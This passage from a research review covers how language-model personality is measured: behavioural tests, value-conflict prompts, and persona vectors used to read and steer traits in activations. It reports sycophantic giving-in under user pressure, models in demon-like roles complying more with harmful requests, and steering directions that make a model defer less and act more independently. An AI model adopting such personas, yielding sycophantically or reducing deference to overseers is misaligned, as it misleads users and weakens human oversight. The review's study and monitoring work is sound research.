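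A model's "Planful" score depends on the plans that appear in the record. Almost every OpenAI model scored below average, but some of their planning may be missing from the record because OpenAI does not publish its models' raw reasoning. Planfulness correlated at .38 with success on the tasks, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that it directly helps. But newer models are both more planful and generally more capable, which could produce the same correlation.

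The six factors had almost no relation to the models' Big Five questionnaire scores, with an average absolute correlation of .11. The Planful factor and conscientiousness, one of the more natural pairs, correlated at .12. These weak correlations are unsurprising, since differences in Big Five scores between models come mostly from response bias.

### Pressure and conflicting values

*MTI* (Jeong, 2026) chose four dimensions in advance and designed a behavioural test for each. Reactivity is how much a model's output changes when the wording or setting changes in irrelevant ways. Compliance is how far it follows instructions or gives way to pressure, Sociality is how much it attends to the relationship without being asked, and Resilience is how well it maintains its performance under stress. Jeong tested ten small open models, nine of them post-trained.

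Compliance covered two different behaviors. In one test, the model had to obey formatting rules. In another, a user disputed its opinion five times, at first politely and later with appeals to authority and emotion. Qwen3 was the best at following the formatting rules but never changed its opinion, while Gemma 2 gave in every time. The two measures correlated at .00 across the nine post-trained models. With so few models, the true correlation could be as high as .66 in either direction, but the contrast between Qwen3 and Gemma 2 shows that a model can have one kind of compliance without the other. The definition of "strictness in following instructions", one of the candidates from Zierahn and colleagues, would need to distinguish between the two.

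The other dimensions are less convincing. Eight of the nine post-trained models scored between .92 and .97 on Resilience, so it hardly distinguishes them. Jeong presents the system as measuring behaviour instead of self-report, but two of the measures also use models' ratings of themselves. Simple scripts scored the rest without any human check.

Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, used Claude to identify the values expressed in its own replies across 308,210 real conversations. They found 3,307 values, from "historical accuracy" to "filial piety", and sorted them into five groups: practical, epistemic (concerned with knowledge), social, protective and personal. Practical and epistemic values made up more than half of all mentions. The software grouped values with similar meanings, so the groups are more like categories of meaning than personality dimensions. They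 did not test whether a model that expresses one practical value more than other models do also expresses the other practical values more.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, used this catalogue to write more than 300,000 requests in which two values conflict. In one, a user about to meet the board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to cloud computing will halve IT costs. Twelve models from four developers responded. Claude models tended to prioritise ethical responsibility, Gemini models emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok efficiency. Forcing a choice between values reveals differences that shared politeness might hide. But Claude 4 Opus identified the values in every reply, using categories drawn from Claude conversations, so the comparison may reflect Claude's view of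 the other models.

### How the lists compare

Three of these projects produced dimensions on which one can score a model. This table matches them roughly by content:

| Theme | Models' self-reports | Records of agents' work | Jeong's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth and engagement | Responsiveness | Responsible, Energetic | Sociality |
| Giving way to the user | Deference | – | Compliance |
| Caution and refusal | Guardedness | – | – |
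| Confidence | Boldness | Absolutist, in part | – |
| Amount and form of text | Verbosity | Talkative | – |
| Planning and analysis | – | Planful, Deliberate | – |
| Sensitivity to wording | – | – | Reactivity |
| Performance under stress | – | – | Resilience |

Only warmth appears in all three, and its measures differ widely, from a model's opinion of itself to how often it writes "please". Many of the gaps arise because a study's tasks or questions gave a dimension little or no chance to appear. Programming tasks rarely give a model a reason to refuse, so caution was unlikely to appear in the agents' records, just as marmosets tested alone could not show agreeableness. A questionnaire about conversation has no items on how an agent plans its work. Nobody has yet scored the same large set of models on all these dimensions, which would show whether dimensions with similar names rank the models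 similarly.

Any such list may also go out of date quickly. Among the 80 models Zhao and colleagues studied, release date correlated at −.68 with Responsible and −.53 with Energetic, so newer agents write much less sociably. If developers continue in this direction until all agents are equally terse, these two factors will disappear.

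## Can traits be read from a model's internal activity?

Self-descriptions and records of agents' work are both text that a model has produced. Anyone who can run a model on their own computers can also record every number it computes while producing that text. Psychologists have nothing comparable for people, since a brain scan shows far less of what the brain is doing. If a trait is an internal tendency that influences behaviour, the numbers a model computes are a reasonable place to look for it.

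A language model processes text in layers. At each token, every layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers, and each produces 8,192 of these numbers per token. To find a trait, researchers usually look for a direction, which is a set of weights, one for each number in a layer. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a single score, much as a questionnaire's scoring key combines many answers into one score.

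### How to find a direction

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the best-known method in *Persona Vectors* (2025). They studied unwanted traits such as sycophancy, hallucination (making up facts) and "evil". Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, used the same method for the Big Five, with separate directions for the two ends of each dimension, such as "outgoing" and "solitary". It has four steps:

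1. A capable language model reads a description of the trait and writes five pairs of instructions. One instruction in each pair brings out the trait and the other suppresses it. It also writes 40 questions that might reveal the trait.
2. The model under study answers half of the questions under both kinds of instruction, while software records its activations.
3. The researchers average the activations over the replies that show the trait, do the same for the replies that suppress it, and subtract. The difference is the trait's direction, also called a persona vector.
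4. They test the direction on the other 20 questions, with another model scoring the replies from 0 to 100, and use the layer where it works best.

Sofroniew and colleagues derived their emotion vectors from stories in much the same way. If *a* stands for the activations and *v* for the direction, then

- trait score (the projection of *a* onto *v*) = (a · v) / |v|
- steered activations = a + αv,

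where α sets how strongly the researcher pushes the model towards the trait, or away from it if α is negative.

Suppose a layer produced only two numbers per token. Extraverted replies average (5, 6) and introverted ones (2, 2), so the direction from introverted to extraverted is (3, 4), which has a length of 5. A new reply with activations of (4, 3) scores (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) ÷ 5 = 4.8. The extraverted average scores 7.8 and the introverted average 2.8, so the new reply is 40% of the way from introverted to extraverted. Adding half of the direction changes (4, 3) to (5.5, 5), which raises the score to 7.3.

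A developer could use such scores to notice a change in a model before its users do. According to *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), Chen and colleagues showed that persona vectors can detect shifts in a model's character after further training.

### Steering the Big Five

Feng and colleagues found that most of their directions changed replies as intended. This table shows how strongly GPT-4.1-mini judged the replies to express each trait:

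| Direction | No steering | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventive | 63.3 | 88.4 | 96.1 |
| Outgoing | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Dependable | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Careless | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Compassionate | 90.8 | 95.9 | 97.1 |
| Self-interested | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |
| Calm | 96.1 | 96.6 | 95.5 |
| Nervous | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |

Without steering, the model already seemed very dependable, calm and compassionate. Models' questionnaire answers show the same flattering profile, but here it comes from replies to other questions, so the questionnaire answers may be partly accurate. Still, a reply can sound dependable without showing how the model would handle a long task.

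*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) sorts 53 traits by how strongly a model already expresses them and how much steering adds. It calls a trait "natural" if unsteered replies scored at least 70 and steering added no more than 10 points, and "steerable" if unsteered replies scored below 70 and steering added at least 10. All nine traits related to agents' work, such as "resourceful" and "goal-oriented", were natural in both models tested, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Of 19 general traits, which included the Big Five, 16 were steerable in Qwen3-8B but only seven in gpt-oss-20b.

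The contrast between the two models is tentative, because gpt-oss-20b also judged the replies, including its own. Zeng and colleagues didn't compare their directions with random ones, so simply disturbing the network may account for some of the changes.

Steering has worked better in some studies than in others. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (Frising and Balcells, 2025) reports that steering could make Llama 3.3 70B choose more extraverted or more introverted statements about itself. But the effect disappeared when the prompt described an extraverted character, and open-ended replies hardly changed. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (Blas, Jia and Ferrara, 2026) reports much better results with open-ended questions, such as what the model would do if it saw children throwing rocks at a tied-up dog. In 11 of 14 models, adding a direction changed the Big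 Five traits more than a strong personality prompt did.

The difference may come from how each team steered the model. Frising and Balcells added the direction only at the last token of the prompt, while Blas and colleagues added it throughout the reply and found that adding it less often weakened the effect. Blas and colleagues also tested a much wider range of steering strengths. But the model's replies in their study were at most 64 tokens long, so they don't show whether the trait would last through a conversation.

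### Are the five directions separate?

The cosine of the angle between two directions measures how much they overlap. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. If the openness direction in the two-number example is (1, 0), its cosine with the extraversion direction is .6. Adding half of the extraversion direction, a step of length 2.5, then also raises the openness score by 2.5 × .6 = 1.5.

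Frising and Balcells had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters. They then used regression to find the direction, or combination of activations, that best predicted each trait score. The five directions were nearly at right angles to each other, meaning they were nearly independent. The directions also distinguished adjectives for high and low levels of each trait.

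The right angles are weak evidence on their own. Two random directions in a space with 8,192 dimensions typically have a cosine of about .01, so even meaningless directions would be nearly independent. The result with adjectives is better evidence that these directions represent the traits.

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, concluded instead that the five directions share much of their structure. They computed each direction as the difference between average activations for BIG5-CHAT dialogues written to show high and low levels of the trait. In four models, three components accounted for 93% to 96% of the variance among the five directions. These figures are less striking than they look, because three components would account for 60% of the variance even if the directions were unrelated and equally long, or 75% if the analysis first subtracted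 their average.

Differences in method probably explain part of the disagreement. If texts written to sound extraverted also sound open to new experiences, subtracting averages will put some openness into the extraversion direction. Regression is less likely to do this because it fits the direction that best predicts the score.

Steering a model along one trait's direction can change other traits even when the directions are at right angles to each other. Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, report that simply adding several trait directions fails because they interfere, and propose a method that puts them at right angles. But Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, found that forcing directions to be at right angles did not remove the effects on other traits and could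 weaken steering. Later layers can mix what an earlier layer kept separate. The traits also overlap in the text itself, since warm replies are often talkative.

Blas and colleagues tested whether these side effects follow the human pattern, in which agreeableness, conscientiousness and low neuroticism tend to go together, as do extraversion and openness. None of the 13 models they analysed showed the whole pattern. Ten linked agreeableness with conscientiousness, but only four linked extraversion with openness, and only one linked neuroticism with low conscientiousness.

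They also report how much the other traits moved when they steered one, but they measure this with an average of correlations. If one trait rises by two points while another rises by a tenth of a point, and both rise steadily, the correlation is still close to 1. The measure can therefore show that traits move together, but not whether the side effects are large enough to matter.

Zeng and colleagues steered two traits at once in Qwen3-8B, testing all 171 pairs of their general traits at full strength. The model expressed both traits in 64 pairs, one trait dominated in 67, and both weakened substantially in 40. Those 40 pairs all combined two steerable traits, so none included a trait that the model already showed by default.

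Side effects can be larger than the intended effect. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes five directions for agent traits, such as persistence and autonomy. All five mainly made the model act more independently and defer less. The persistence direction increased measured persistence by 0.52 standard deviations and measured autonomy by 1.29. A researcher who measured only persistence would have thought the direction worked as intended.

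### Mapping characters instead of traits

Lu and colleagues started with roles rather than the Big Five. With the help of a language model, they listed 275 roles, from "consultant" and "teenager" to "ghost" and "leviathan". They gave Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B five descriptions of each role and 240 questions, which produced 1,200 replies per role. After a judge removed replies that did not fit the role, they averaged the activations for each role and used principal component analysis to find the main differences between roles.

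The labels in this table are theirs, and they consider the ones for the third component especially uncertain:

| Component | Gemma | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | role-playing to assistant-like | role-playing to assistant-like | role-playing to assistant-like |
| 2 | informal to systematic | collective to individual | collective to individual |
| 3 | solitary to relational | empathetic to blunt | passionate to robotic |

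The first component was almost the same in all three models, with correlations above .92. Bards and ghosts were at one end, reviewers and consultants at the other, and the default assistant was very close to the consultants' end. Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the default assistant's activations minus the average for the roles, a direction closely related to the first component.

None of these components clearly matches a Big Five dimension, although "solitary to relational" resembles extraversion and "empathetic to blunt" resembles agreeableness. This is partly due to the method. The list included swarms and sea monsters, which are not part of human personality studies. Lu and colleagues also used unrotated components, while Big Five researchers rotate their factors.

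A second analysis used 240 traits instead of roles, which allows a fairer comparison with the Big Five. The main component ran from traits such as "conscientious", "methodical" and "calm" to "flippant", "mercurial" and "bitter". In Big Five terms, this mixes conscientiousness with low neuroticism and some agreeableness. Four of the Big Five merged similarly in the 244-model study.

Much of this structure seems to exist before post-training. When the base version of Gemma processed the same replies, it had nearly identical components. When Lu and colleagues steered base models towards the assistant, the models' self-descriptions mentioned agreeable traits such as "kind" and "friendly" more often. Gemma's also became less extraverted and less neurotic, while Llama's became less open. The Big Five words are therefore useful for describing the axis, even though it isn't one of the five traits.

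Position on the axis also predicted behaviour to some extent. Lu and colleagues gave models a role and an innocent question, then made a harmful request. The further a model had moved from the assistant in its first reply, the more often it complied, with correlations of .39 to .52. But distance from the assistant doesn't capture everything important about a role, since models playing demons were much more likely to comply than those playing angels, even though both were about equally far away.

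A model's position was not very stable. It stayed close to the assistant persona in conversations about programming but drifted away when users discussed emotional problems or asked the model about its own nature. The latest user message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position. A score from one reply is therefore more like a person's mood than a trait, and measuring a trait would require averaging scores over many kinds of conversation.

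### A cause of behaviour or knowledge about people?

A questionnaire score gives no direct evidence that a trait causes anything. Researchers can change a model's internal activity along a direction and see whether its behaviour changes. Borsboom and colleagues said that factor analysis lacks an account of the processes inside the individual, and these experiments come closer to providing one.

But adding a direction only shows that an artificial push can change behaviour. Alcohol makes many people more talkative, but it doesn't explain why some sober people talk more than others. Lu and colleagues have stronger evidence because they also limited the model's own movement along the axis, returning its activations to a set level whenever they moved too far from the assistant end. This reduced harmful replies to prompts with harmful personas by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four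 benchmarks. The model's own movement along the axis therefore seems to have contributed to those replies.

It is harder to tell whether a vector reflects a model's own disposition or only its information about a trait. Persona vectors come from a model that is following instructions to show the trait, so they may represent information about extraverts rather than how extraverted the default assistant is. A model needs that information even to interpret a message about a party. The vectors may also capture only the style of a trait. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports that an agreeableness vector made replies sound warmer but did not consistently make the model commit to helping others.

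Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, tried to rule out that the trait features they found merely reflected wording. For each trait, they used 500 pairs of opposite reactions to the same situations. They then searched for matching features with a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Their conscientiousness feature was active for 347 of the conscientious reactions and 31 of the opposite ones. After they reworded the texts, the numbers were 349 and 20. The neuroticism feature was less robust. It was active for 322 of the neurotic reactions and 48 of the opposite ones before the rewording, and for 252 and 101 afterwards.

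These features respond when the model reads about somebody's reaction, so they are involved in understanding reactions. Changing them also shifted the advice the model gave in a separate set of situations, so the same feature can affect behaviour too. But the selection rule was lenient, because a feature qualified if it changed the reply as intended on just one test question.

Finding a direction for each Big Five trait also doesn't show that the Big Five are the right traits. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (Zai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used Carl Jung's scheme of eight mental functions, which he did not derive from factor analysis, and found a direction for all eight in each of three models. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering moved the questionnaire score for "extraverted feeling" between 39.7 and 92.4 out of 100, although the smallest range in any model was under 10 points.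 A model trained on so much human writing probably has a usable direction for almost any trait people can describe.

A possible remedy is to search for traits without naming them first. *persona cartography charting language model personality*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes this because models may have "weird personas" that human psychology would not predict. Lu and colleagues' components come closer to this, but a person or a model still had to write the list of roles.

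Scores are also hard to compare between different models. Llama and Qwen each learn their own activations, so their scores have no common scale, and a 4.8 in one does not mean the same as a 4.8 in the other. Two versions of the same model seem much easier to compare, since Gemma's components were nearly identical before and after post-training. Internal directions are therefore better for tracking how one model changes than for ranking many models on a trait the way Big Five scores rank people.
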